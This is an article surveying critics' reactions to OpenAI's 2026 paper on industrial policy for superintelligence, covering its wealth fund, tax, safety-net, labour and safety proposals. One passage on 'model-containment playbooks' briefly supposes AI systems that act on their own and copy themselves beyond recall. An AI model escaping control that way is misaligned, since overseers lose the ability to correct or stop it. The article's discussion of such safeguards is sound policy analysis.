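# Critical reception of OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

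## What OpenAI proposed in April 2026 and how it was presented

"Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First" is a 13-page paper that OpenAI published on 6 April 2026. It contains 20 ideas for how the United States might prepare for superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans use AI. Some concern money and work, such as a public investment fund for all citizens, higher taxes on capital and trials of a four-day week. Others concern safety, including audits of the most capable models. Critics on the left and right, in the labour movement and in AI safety attacked the paper, often for conflicting reasons, while other readers thought it worth engaging with.

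Industrial policy usually means government action to steer particular industries through funding, rules, taxes or purchases. OpenAI uses the phrase more loosely, and its paper covers welfare benefits, working hours and corporate governance as well as power lines and laboratories. OpenAI lists the tools as "research funding, workforce development, market-shaping tools, and targeted regulation", in a passage that the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026).

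### Authors and argument

OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles policy, produced the paper with researchers who work on the company's models. The team's newsletter, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, describes the ideas as "co-developed." Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he led a group of researchers who suggested many of the proposals and commented on all of them. At the company's launch-day event, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), Ecoffet said he had never worked on a policy document before. He also said that many of his colleagues had gone from writing most of their own code to having AI write it during the months of drafting, and that they brought that sense of speed to the text.

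OpenAI addresses policymakers in Washington and argues that they should do more than they have planned. It grants in the newsletter that the case for leaving markets alone is strong in normal times, because competition and entrepreneurship have raised living standards. But it argues that government has a larger part to play when a new technology brings opportunities and risks that "existing institutions aren't equipped to manage", and it puts superintelligence in that class. OpenAI concludes in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

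The precedents OpenAI cites in the paper are the Progressive Era of the early 1900s and the New Deal, the 1930s reforms that created social insurance, minimum wages and legal rights for unions. OpenAI credits both with adapting the social contract to electricity, combustion engines and mass production. The paper's three goals are to share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks and democratise access to AI. The risks range from economic disruption and misuse in cybersecurity and biology to "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems", where alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims its makers intend. Crews (2026) quotes this passage at the start of his critique in *Welcome to the Machine*. OpenAI also concedes that the economic gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

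### The twenty ideas

OpenAI sorts its ideas into eleven on the economy and nine on safety and resilience.

| Building an open economy | Building a resilient society |
|---|---|
| Worker voice in AI deployment | Safety systems for emerging risks |
| AI-first entrepreneurs | AI trust stack |
| Right to AI | Auditing regimes for frontier AI |
| Modernised tax base | Model-containment playbooks |
| Public wealth fund | Mission-aligned corporate governance |
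| Faster grid expansion | Guardrails for government use of AI |
| Efficiency dividends for workers | Mechanisms for public input |
| Adaptive safety nets | Incident reporting systems |
| Portable benefits | International AI coordination network |
| Pathways into human-centred work | |
| Faster scientific discovery | |

About half of these drew most of the fire, and their wording matters for the disputes that followed.

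Under *worker voice*, employees would get "a formal way to collaborate with management" over how their employer uses AI. They could direct AI first at dangerous, repetitive or exhausting tasks, and press for limits on uses that make jobs worse or undermine fair scheduling and pay. OpenAI does not specify a legal form for this. The familiar one is collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a binding agreement on pay and conditions. The paper never uses that term, according to *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a hostile, almost line-by-line Substack critique from launch day.

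OpenAI mentions unions under *efficiency dividends*, its name for passing AI productivity gains to workers as shorter hours, better benefits or higher pay. Government would encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week for a limited time, with "no loss in pay" and the same output. If the trial worked, the hours saved would become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both. NDTV reported that OpenAI also suggests "benefits bonuses" that rise with productivity. OpenAI proposes incentives for the shorter week, so an employer could decline.

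The *adaptive safety nets* proposal has two steps. Government would first make existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security, work quickly and at scale. It would then prepare a package of cash, training and wage insurance that starts automatically when measures of job disruption pass a set threshold and phases out when conditions settle. The Substack essay objects that OpenAI proposes neither thresholds nor metrics. This is right about thresholds but goes too far on metrics, since Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes the paper naming unemployment rates and "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement".

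Payroll taxes and taxes on wages pay for much of the American safety net, so OpenAI worries that a shift of income from workers to the owners of machines would shrink this revenue just as more people needed help. It suggests that policymakers "could" rely more on taxing capital, through higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI, and perhaps through taxes related to automated labour. It also proposes incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff, modelled on existing research tax credits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Press coverage tended to make the tax proposal sound firmer than it was. The headline on Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, described "a big new tax on rich people like him", although the paper only lists options.

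OpenAI also proposed a *public wealth fund*, a state-run investment fund whose returns would go to all citizens. It would hold long-term assets in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, so that people who own no shares would gain from the growth. Reports on the day described the fund as seeded partly by AI companies. The wording quoted in the Substack essay is again weaker. OpenAI asks government and the AI industry to settle between them "how to best seed the Fund", which doesn't commit any company to contribute.

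The *right to AI* would treat access to AI as "foundational for participation in the modern economy", like literacy, electricity and the internet. It would mean affordable access and training for workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and poorer communities. Critics of OpenAI's motives seized on this proposal because it would create a right to a service that the company sells.

OpenAI proposes expanding the grid through public-private partnerships that would build the energy infrastructure AI needs. Investment credits, subsidies or government equity stakes would lower the cost of capital, and a narrow federal power would speed up transmission lines between regions. It also says data centres should "pay their own way on energy so that households aren't subsidizing them".

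Four economic proposals attracted less attention. OpenAI proposed small grants and ready-made back-office support for workers who start AI-based businesses. It also proposed health cover, pensions and training that workers keep when they change jobs. Public investment in wages and training would help displaced workers move into childcare, eldercare, teaching and community services. A network of AI-equipped laboratories would test scientific hypotheses at scale.

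The safety audits OpenAI proposed would cover only a small set of highly capable models that pose national security risks, so most AI products would not be audited. OpenAI wants government to develop standards and encourage a profession of auditors now, in preparation for a time when those models would need checks before and after release.

A *model-containment playbook* is a plan, prepared in advance, to limit the harm from a dangerous AI system that is already out in the world. OpenAI means systems that "cannot be easily recalled" because they act on their own and can copy themselves. It points to cybersecurity and public health as fields to learn from. OpenAI leaves the question of how to contain such a system to the people who would write the playbooks.

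Under *Mission-aligned corporate governance*, OpenAI proposes that frontier AI companies, those building the most advanced models, adopt structures that hold them to the public interest. Its example is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It also calls for long-term charitable giving and for safeguards against a company or its insiders capturing AI systems. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

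The other six safety ideas are tools to detect misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, ways to verify what an AI system produced and who is responsible for it (the "trust stack"), legal limits on government use, public consultation on how AI systems should behave, incident reports, and an international network of AI institutes. Ecoffet said at the launch event that the incident reports are modeled on aviation, where near misses go into a shared database so every company can learn from them.

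### What the paper leaves open

OpenAI does not specify the tax rates, the size of the wealth fund, who must pay into it, or who covers the cost when the safety net expands. According to the Substack essay, the paper also identifies no congressional committee, bill or likely supporters, and commits OpenAI to no tax or share of revenue or profit.

OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered them as a "starting point" for others to refine, challenge or choose among. That is a fair reason to leave out rates, which a legislature would set anyway, but a less satisfactory reason for not specifying who would pay. A fund financed by AI companies would be a different policy from one financed by taxpayers, with different winners, and the text does not make clear which of them OpenAI supports.

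### The launch

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the paper publicly in a half-hour interview with Axios. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, reported his view that America needs a new social contract on the scale of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. He named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the most immediate threats. He was offhand about the proposals themselves, saying "Some will be good. Some will be bad." In the video version, *OpenAI's warning*, Mike Allen called the paper an agenda, and Altman replied that "agenda is too strong of a word".

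Allen also told Altman that little of this suited President Trump's Washington, and that an Axios editor thought it read like a Bernie Sanders fever dream. Altman said he had talked to both parties and found more openness than he expected. He gave little evidence that this openness extended to new taxes and benefits, citing only one senior Republican policy figure, whom he would not name, who feared that AI would give capital too much leverage over labour.

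When Allen asked which ideas were most doable, Altman put energy first, because building more of it and holding down electricity prices already had political backing. He considered audits of frontier systems more complex, and placed the big changes to taxes and the economy near the edge of what politicians would consider. He therefore rated energy, the part of the package OpenAI most needs as a builder of data centres, as the most likely to happen and redistribution as the least likely.

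At the launch event, Altman explained the April timing by saying that progress was accelerating and that "we are very close now", though he allowed that the company might be wrong or "hit some wall". He argued that more time for public debate before a decision is due would probably lead to a better decision. He compared the moment to February 2020, when OpenAI's staff were preparing for Covid while San Francisco's restaurants were still full. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that superintelligence did not yet exist.

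To continue the discussion, OpenAI opened an inbox for comments and announced a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models. It also promised a workshop in Washington, to open in May. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. These sums were the only money OpenAI committed to support the paper at launch, and the Substack essay compared them with annualised revenue of $25 billion.

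The paper's timing increased suspicion. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, at a valuation it put near $1 trillion, and that Congress was about to debate AI legislation. On the day the paper was released, *The New Yorker* published a long investigation into whether Altman can be trusted. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers were asking how far to trust OpenAI's words and motives. Allen and VandeHei, whose employer has a licensing deal with OpenAI, called the paper "as much corporate strategy as policy paper" but still thought Altman's admission historic.

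### The main camps of readers

Many critics read the paper as marketing. Salvaggio (2026) makes this charge in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* interprets the progressive proposals as an attempt to court the Democrats, who seemed likely to win the midterm elections. Labour critics share some of this suspicion, but they mainly object that unions won the original New Deal through decades of conflict, while OpenAI offers workers a voice without the means to enforce it.

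People who work on AI safety begin their criticism with the other half of the paper. Mowshowitz called the paper a "PR stunt" that treats the arrival of minds smarter than ours as a problem of jobs and redistribution. Free-market critics such as Clyde Wayne Crews, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute in Washington, object to industrial policy for AI itself, so they would consider the bolder version that labour and safety critics would like even worse.

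Some policy advocates would welcome much of the content if they believed that OpenAI meant it. They include Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and the policy researcher Anton Leicht, both covered by Fortune, who judge the paper against the company's lobbying and spending. Even the friendliest commentators are wary. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* warned that Big Tech's proposals tend to serve Big Tech, before calling this one "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything governments had produced.

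## The charge that the paper serves OpenAI and other rich firms

Many of the critics who call the paper marketing also argue that it would leave the richest companies free to do as they like and send the bill to the public. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*, put this most bluntly on the technology news site Futurism. (UBI is universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.)

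### The wealth fund and the safety net

Wilkins finds it ironic that OpenAI, of all companies, warns that superintelligence could concentrate wealth in a few companies. Beneath the "flowery rhetoric" he sees a corporation arguing that the best way to provide for the poorest is to "let the richest do whatever they want". He cites the proposed public wealth fund as evidence. Nearly 48 million Americans already struggle with hunger, he writes, and OpenAI offers them a stake in AI-driven growth instead of expanding basic income or unemployment insurance. He argues that the fund would make the public's wellbeing depend on the tech industry's booms and busts, and asks what would happen if tech companies had a bad quarter. He says workers need universal healthcare, fresh food and housing that doesn't depend on the stock market, which most wealthy democracies already provide without AI.

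The central step of this argument misreads the paper. The adaptive safety nets in OpenAI's newsletter would strengthen and extend unemployment insurance, so OpenAI is not offering the fund as a replacement for it. They would do the same for food assistance, which bears directly on the hunger Wilkins mentions. The fund is also closer to a basic income than he allows. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI suggests that returns could go directly to citizens regardless of their starting wealth. The main difference is that a basic income would be a set amount, while the fund's payments would depend on its investment returns.

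Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, makes a more careful version of the same objection. He acknowledges that OpenAI also wants higher capital gains taxes to support the safety net. But he thinks the fund would in effect enrol every citizen in "a generative AI mutual fund" and so tie social programmes to the industry's success. The fund OpenAI describes would loosen that tie a little by holding diversified assets, including shares in companies that merely use AI. But those companies and AI developers could still lose value together if AI disappointed investors.

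Such a fund makes most sense as insurance against the future OpenAI predicts, in which profits rise while wages fall. It would be poor insurance against a crash in AI shares, when people might lose their jobs and their dividends at once. Salvaggio's point also implies, although he doesn't say so, that citizens whose yearly payment depends on AI profits have a reason to vote against rules that would reduce those profits.

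A narrower version of Wilkins's complaint, about who would pay, is valid. Nemitz (2026), who teaches law at the College of Europe and was a senior official at the European Commission until 2025, finds the fund "intriguing". But in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, he objects that AI companies' contributions to it would be voluntary, and he wants a mandatory contribution.

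*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, the launch-day Substack essay, calls the proposed fund perhaps the most substantive idea in the paper, but also a "rhetorical tithe" because OpenAI pledges nothing to start it. Existing funds have a source of revenue. According to the essay, Norway taxes oil at about 78%, and Alaska's constitution dedicates 25% of the state's mineral royalties to its fund.

### Public money for AI and its power supply

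Salvaggio coined "policymercial" for what he considers "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals". His clearest example is the proposal to help workers start businesses in which AI handles the overhead. He finds no stated role for government in it and calls it a product pitch. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI also suggests grants and back-office support, which are ordinary tools of small-business policy, though it does not say who would fund them.

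The Substack author also objects to the idea, arguing that a paralegal in Ohio who lost a job to an OpenAI model would have to compete, with a microgrant and a template contract, against companies that can spend billions on computing. That would be hopeless for someone founding an AI company, but it is less of a problem for someone using AI to run a small local practice, which seems closer to what OpenAI has in mind.

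The right to AI is more open to the charge. OpenAI wants a baseline level of AI capability to be widely available, partly through free or low-cost access. The New Republic observed that calling AI an economic necessity is also a very good way for the company to gain paying subscribers. The Substack essay contrasts the proposal with the New Deal's electrification of rural America, when government supplied the power itself because private companies had failed to serve rural and poor communities. On the author's reading, OpenAI wants government to subsidise a private company's product instead.

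OpenAI's wording does not go quite that far. A government could pursue the same goal by building a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Salvaggio notes that SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, included such a cluster, called CalCompute. A government could also offer free models that anyone can run, or buy people subscriptions to ChatGPT. All of these would fit the proposal but would be worth very different amounts to OpenAI. A disinterested author would probably have specified one.

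OpenAI's speakers have an answer to the suspicion that they only want to sell more computing. According to IT Brief UK, one of them argued that if computing power stays scarce, the richest companies and individuals will dominate access to it, whereas abundant infrastructure could spread the benefits. This is a plausible argument for building more infrastructure, but it leaves open whether taxpayers should help pay for it.

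Salvaggio notes that OpenAI moves directly from a passage about schools, libraries and underserved communities to its request for energy credits and subsidies. He objects that those communities bear the most direct burdens of data centres and energy development. The Substack author says this is the section where the company's business interests and its proposals become "indistinguishable". OpenAI's data-centre programme, Stargate, involves $500 billion of planned investment and nearly 10 gigawatts of capacity, and the subsidies would go to the companies building such centres. The author doesn't oppose the subsidies, reasoning that companies routinely ask for them and that there is a reasonable case for public help with the grid, and only objects that OpenAI doesn't label its request as a company asking for subsidies.

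OpenAI's principle that data centres should pay their own way would protect people as electricity customers but not as taxpayers, who would fund the credits and subsidies. Public equity stakes could give taxpayers a return on their money, but OpenAI presents them as one option among several.

Nemitz welcomes the principle that data centres should cover their own costs but asks how anyone could check that they do. OpenAI proposes neither mandatory disclosure of energy and water use nor independent verification. He cites an April 2026 press investigation that found Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had secured a clause in EU law to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google submitted blank forms or no data at all. Microsoft's electricity consumption rose from 10.8 million megawatt-hours in 2020 to 29.8 million in 2024.

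Most of this evidence concerns Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and the owner of about 27% of the company, so it is a poor guide to OpenAI's own intentions. It does show a practical gap in the proposal, because regulators cannot tell whether a data centre covers its costs unless they know how much power it uses and what the grid spent to supply it.

### Safety work and its costs

Salvaggio is harsher about the safety half of the paper. He thinks OpenAI is handing governments the research it once promised to do itself. The company had pledged 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. Salvaggio writes that the team received 1–2%, on ageing hardware, before Altman oversaw its dissolution, and that its replacement lasted 16 months. OpenAI now wants government to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,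 a federal body, and to help build audit standards and an international network of AI institutes. As Salvaggio reads it, this would make companies responsible for testing models before release and leave the public to deal with whatever happened afterwards.

Some of this shift is desirable whoever proposes it. No company can credibly audit itself, and a government without its own experts has to take OpenAI's word about its models. The split is less one-sided than Salvaggio suggests, because OpenAI wants audits to continue after release and companies to report incidents to the authorities. His complaint is stronger when it comes to funding, because OpenAI commits none of its own money to the auditors or the institutes.

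Salvaggio is also right that some of the ideas need no government. OpenAI calls for structured public input so that engineers and executives don't decide in private how AI systems should behave. "OpenAI could implement this tomorrow," he writes. OpenAI also recommends that other frontier developers become public benefit corporations, which requires even less of OpenAI because it already is one.

The Substack author doubts that the legal form achieves much, and knows of no reported case in which a shareholder successfully sued to enforce a company's public mission. OpenAI's conversion also removed a cap on investors' returns of 100 times their investment. Profits above that cap would have gone to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI also proposes charitable giving, which could cost it a significant sum, but it suggests no amount.

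Nemitz raises the opposite worry, that the safety rules would help OpenAI too much by creating "a regulatory moat that only well-resourced incumbents" could cross. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* describes how safety rules raise compliance costs and technical barriers, which weigh more heavily on smaller competitors and so make the companies that helped write the rules more dominant. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to constrain it.

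The text gives this charge only limited support. The audits would cover only the most capable models, and in a later appeal to Congress OpenAI again said that frontier safety requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups. A company that wanted to burden small rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for their exemption. Nemitz finds the exemption suspicious too, because it would let OpenAI control the frontier while smaller firms stayed below it. Expensive audits could deter newcomers from building frontier models, but these models already cost so much to train that an audit would probably add little to the expense. Nemitz also calls OpenAI's promises "largely unenforceable", but unenforceable rules would not keep competitors out.

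His criticism of what OpenAI left out is more persuasive. None of the twenty ideas concerns antitrust enforcement, even though OpenAI warns that a few firms may capture the economic gains. OpenAI would tax some of those gains and share others through the fund, but leave the firms' market power alone. Readers who see concentrated power as the main danger will find this a large gap, because companies that dominate a market can also lobby to lower the taxes and shrink the fund.

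Nemitz overstates his case when he says the paper doesn't mention data privacy protections. In its summary, OpenAI says its "trust stack" should preserve privacy and calls for legal limits on how governments use AI. But neither idea, as summarised, would restrict what AI companies collect from their own users, which is presumably the protection that Nemitz, a European data lawyer, has in mind.

### What OpenAI would give up

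OpenAI's tax proposals fit badly with the claim that it wants the richest to do whatever they like, because the higher taxes on capital would fall on the company and its shareholders if OpenAI succeeds. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) praised the deregulatory parts of the paper but rejected its "central planning and redistribution". A free-market critic would be unlikely to make that objection to a plan that left big companies alone.

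The timing favours OpenAI, however. A company pays little tax on profits and sustained returns until it has them, and The New Republic notes that the business of building large language models has struggled to make a profit. Cheaper capital for power plants would help OpenAI much sooner. Altman also ranked energy as more doable than redistribution, so OpenAI could receive subsidies years before it paid any of the new taxes, if it ever paid them.

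The Substack author points out that the tax proposal leaves it to other people to ask OpenAI for more money one day, and lists things the company could do now without any new law. For example, OpenAI could put money into a wealth fund, accept separate electricity rates wherever it operates so that households don't share its costs, or restore the limits on investors' returns that it had recently abolished.

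OpenAI could reply that a company that taxes itself alone gives its competitors an advantage, which is why societies use legislation. This partly justifies not making a large contribution to the fund alone. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI made no conditional offer, such as naming a tax rate it would support or promising to pay into the fund if its main competitors did the same. Such an offer would have cost OpenAI nothing until others joined, and would have made the paper much harder to dismiss.

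OpenAI did offer a programme of fellowships, research grants and API credits. The Substack author considers the credits the paper's biggest concession, but a poor one. OpenAI can supply them for the small extra cost of running its models more, and researchers can use them only on OpenAI's own service. The author compares them to "a coupon for their own store" that OpenAI presents as a public investment.

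The comparison is fair for the credits but less so for the rest of the programme. The author describes the fellowships as "paid in the company's own product", but the OpenAI announcement lists the credits separately from the fellowships and grants. Researchers who test AI models also have to pay for access, so the credits would have some use. Even so, OpenAI offered grants only for studying policy ideas and no contribution to the policies themselves.

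The author, who is "unabashedly pro-AI" and has worked in the field throughout their career, argues that OpenAI has misjudged its own interests, because a paper that makes no concessions will not win over the people who are blocking its data centres. The author calls this "a survival argument". Organised local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $162 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and June 2025. Other industries survived similar hostility by accepting real costs. Railway companies accepted regulated rates, and oil companies in the North Sea accepted Norway's 78% tax because the alternative was nationalisation.

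### Proposals too large to pass

The New Republic focuses more on the paper's political use. It says OpenAI borrows some of the Democrats' favourite words, such as "access, agency, and opportunity", and that its case for government and industry working together sounds like the Biden administration. The magazine calls the paper "a convenient artifact" for the company to point to if Democrats swept the midterm elections. It expects OpenAI to tell politicians that superintelligence is coming anyway, so they can either take the company's advice or answer for the consequences. The magazine connects this to the growing backlash against data centres, which had already produced calls for a federal moratorium. It doubts that OpenAI's lobbyists will "pound the pavement for social democratic programs".

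The paper's vocabulary is weak evidence that OpenAI was courting Democrats, and some of the content suggests otherwise. The Substack essayist notes that President Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 calling for a sovereign wealth fund, so OpenAI's proposed fund also matches a Republican initiative. The essayist agrees that most of the proposals are liberal but considers them politically incoherent, because the company has aligned itself with an administration that would reject nearly all of them. If OpenAI was courting Democrats, it put its standing with that administration at some risk. OpenAI's lobbying, about which The New Republic was doubtful, is a better test than the paper's tone, because anyone can check where the company spends its money.

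Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reached a similar test through a different argument, which does not require any of the proposals to be bad or self-serving. He wrote on X, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, that the ideas are fundamental changes to society and "heavy political lifts" that won't simply "emerge as an organic alternative". Read that way, he concluded, the paper is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

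Regulatory nihilism here means opposing regulation in practice while offering no workable replacement. Suppose legislators are considering a modest bill that would make AI companies publish their safety plans. A company that opposes the bill needs to say what it would prefer. If it can point to a new social contract, with a wealth fund and a shorter working week, it looks more ambitious than the legislators. If the new social contract has no chance of passing, the company avoids both the large reform and the small one.

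This also weakens the defence that OpenAI proposed taxes on itself. A tax that never becomes law costs a company nothing, so the company can recommend a very high one. A more ambitious proposal may be safer to endorse if it is less likely to pass.

Leicht did not think that OpenAI had to use the paper in this way. He said that in a better version, the AI industry would redirect its political funding and lobbying skill towards advancing this kind of agenda. He therefore objected to the lack of political work behind the ideas, not to their general direction. But he said the paper's "vague nature and timing" did not make him too optimistic.

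Some of the paper's proposals would not be hard to enact, which somewhat weakens Leicht's argument. Legislators could pass rules on incident reporting, or pay for work on audit standards, without rewriting the social contract. OpenAI later pressed Congress to pass frontier safety rules before it adjourned and said that "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good". That is nearly the opposite of the tactic Leicht described. But OpenAI said only that it expects to support a suitable bill, and it can decide later which bills are suitable.

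### Whether self-interest makes a proposal bad

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who used to head AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She considered this a reason to make sure that the conversation "does not end with the same company that started it", rather than a reason to dismiss the paper.

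This conclusion seems right, because most of the ideas do not depend on OpenAI, and its motives do not make them any worse. The Substack essay notes that Senator Mark Warner proposed legislation on portable benefits in 2019, and it traces nearly all of the other proposals to earlier bills or policy papers. On the safety net, an independent paper by Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center argued that Congress should expand unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, including those who cannot prove that AI took their jobs. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomed OpenAI's proposal as being in line with these recommendations.

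Self-interest better explains what OpenAI left out. It did not say who would pay into the fund or whether a right to AI would mean buying its products, and it did not address competition law. Each of these gaps suits the company. Other authors could keep most of the twenty ideas and settle these points differently, for instance by requiring AI companies to contribute to the fund and letting people use their right to AI with any provider, including a public one.

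Arguing about motives for too long distracts from regulation. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Critics who want to tax AI profits or audit frontier models can treat OpenAI's endorsement as a concession and draft the legislation themselves.

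Salvaggio would find this too relaxed. He argues that OpenAI tends to take over the discussion of what policy could be, attach it to a charismatic leader and then undermine it, which leaves little room for real negotiation. This is his answer to the objection that companies naturally look after themselves and that it hurts no one if OpenAI promotes some decent policies along the way. He recalls that in the company's early days Altman proposed that "the five of us would decide" when the right use of the technology was not obvious. OpenAI's research grants bring in other authors, but OpenAI chooses who receives them.

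## Labour critics and the missing role for unions

Trade unionists share Salvaggio's concern about who writes the plan. They also doubt that workers will cooperate with an arrangement that a technology company designed for them, since workers have to use AI systems, correct the systems' mistakes and live with the effects on their jobs. Kevin Callinan made this case for the Irish union Fórsa in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*, published in the *Business Post* on 16 April 2026.

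### Workers as recipients

Callinan thinks many of OpenAI's proposals are "worth engaging with seriously". He agrees that AI's productivity gains call for a new way of sharing prosperity, and that existing safety nets suited a different economy. He also shares Leicht's suspicion of proposals so large that they delay regulation.

He mainly objects that the plan gives workers no part except to benefit from it. He calls the paper "a social contract written by and for capital", which treats citizens "as recipients". Recipients depend on a legislature or an employer to keep paying, whereas workers who negotiated the same benefit can hold the employer to it, and can strike if the employer tries to drop it from the next contract.

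Callinan counts one use of the word "union" in the 13 pages, as does the launch-day Substack essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*. The word appears in the proposal for trials of a shorter working week. Unions would help run these trials but would gain no new power to insist on them.

A word count is a crude test, though, because OpenAI also wants AI at work to respect "labor rights", which in the United States include the right to form a union. A union would also bargain for much the same limits on harmful uses of AI as OpenAI suggests. The Substack author complains that OpenAI describes the results of organised labour but leaves out the power that produces them. The author thinks OpenAI did this on purpose, because a call to unionise white-collar workers would have alienated business and left the plan "dead on arrival". That may be right, but OpenAI was willing to suggest higher taxes on capital,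 which business also dislikes.

Callinan also criticises his own government. He points out that OpenAI's paper mentions unions once, while Ireland's National Digital and AI Strategy lists 90 actions and doesn't mention them at all. Ireland's public health service, the HSE, drew up its AI strategy with a working group of more than 30 organisations, none of which represented workers, although patients had a "Citizens' Jury". The HSE has no AI products to sell, so a company's self-interest cannot be the only reason such plans leave unions out.

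The omission can also make the technology work less well. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* quotes Roy Bahat, Thomas Kochan and Liba Wenig Rubenstein, who argue that companies get the best returns on new technology when they combine it with training, redesigned work and "worker input". Workers who expect a system to replace them have little reason to point out its errors or explain the undocumented habits that keep an office running, but a job guarantee would give them one. A plan from above may still win some cooperation, since employers often introduce technology over objections and get at least compliance. But compliance may not be enough when the employer needs workers to share what they know.

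### One decision under three arrangements

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a "voice" for workers. Suppose a health service wants an AI system to answer routine calls at a contact centre and to score the staff on the calls they still take. The staff could have a say through consultation, a joint committee or a union contract.

| | Consultation | Joint committee | Binding contract |
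|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Managers, after asking for comments | Usually managers, after staff and managers study the plan together | Managers and the union jointly, on the points the contract covers |
| If workers object | Managers can go ahead | The committee can recommend changes, which managers can normally refuse | The union can demand that managers keep to the agreed terms |
| Who enforces the outcome | Nobody | Nobody outside the workplace, unless a law gives the committee powers | An arbitrator or a court |

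With consultation, the managers might hold a meeting, hear that most of the staff oppose the scoring, and introduce it anyway. A joint committee would see the plan earlier and could test the system. It might persuade the managers not to use the scores in setting pay, but they could reverse that decision when the budget tightened.

A contract might guarantee that nobody loses a job to the system for two years and that no one is disciplined based on a score alone. If a supervisor broke the second rule, the union would file a grievance, and an arbitrator could cancel the punishment. The health service would still get its AI system, so a union contract need not be a veto, although a union with enough leverage could demand one.

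Partnership on AI's *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion* notes that bargaining also lets workers request information during negotiations and ratify the final contract. Joint committees, by comparison, can engage in "study or planning". In the United States an employer must negotiate in good faith with a recognised union about pay, hours and conditions, but doesn't have to agree to anything, so the union's leverage comes mostly from the threat of a strike.

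OpenAI's "formal way to collaborate with management" sounds most like the joint committee. OpenAI's newsletter summarises it more weakly as "formal input", which a consultation could satisfy. The form matters because, since 1935, American law has banned employers from dominating or supporting a labour organisation. The ban was a response to companies setting up compliant in-house unions to keep independent ones out. The federal labour board has applied the ban to staff committees at non-union firms. A non-union company could therefore break the law if it followed OpenAI's idea by setting up a committee and negotiating with it over AI and pay.

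However, a formal voice can give workers real power even without a strike. German employees elect works councils, which can legally block technology that monitors staff until they reach an agreement with the employer or an arbitration panel rules. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study, argues that worker voice needs the support of legal minimum standards and bargaining institutions. OpenAI's sentence is vague enough that Congress could turn it into a right like the German one, or into a channel for suggestions that employers can ignore. Given American practice, labour critics have good reason to assume that without a union the result will be closer to the latter.

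### What unions ask for instead

The main American union documents on AI do not discuss OpenAI's paper. The AFL-CIO, a federation whose unions represent nearly 15 million people, launched its AI agenda in October 2025 (Axios, *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, 2025), half a year before OpenAI published its paper. The first principle in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is that labour and management should negotiate the adoption of new technology.

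The rest of the document is more specific about enforcement than OpenAI's paper. Employers would have to give notice before AI reduced jobs, and tell workers what data they collect. A human would review automated decisions, and workers could appeal against those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Workers could also override an AI system on professional grounds without retaliation. Companies whose systems caused harm would face "significant financial penalties". The AFL-CIO still agrees with much of OpenAI's paper. It also wants AI to make jobs better and safer, with income support and retraining for people who lose their jobs.

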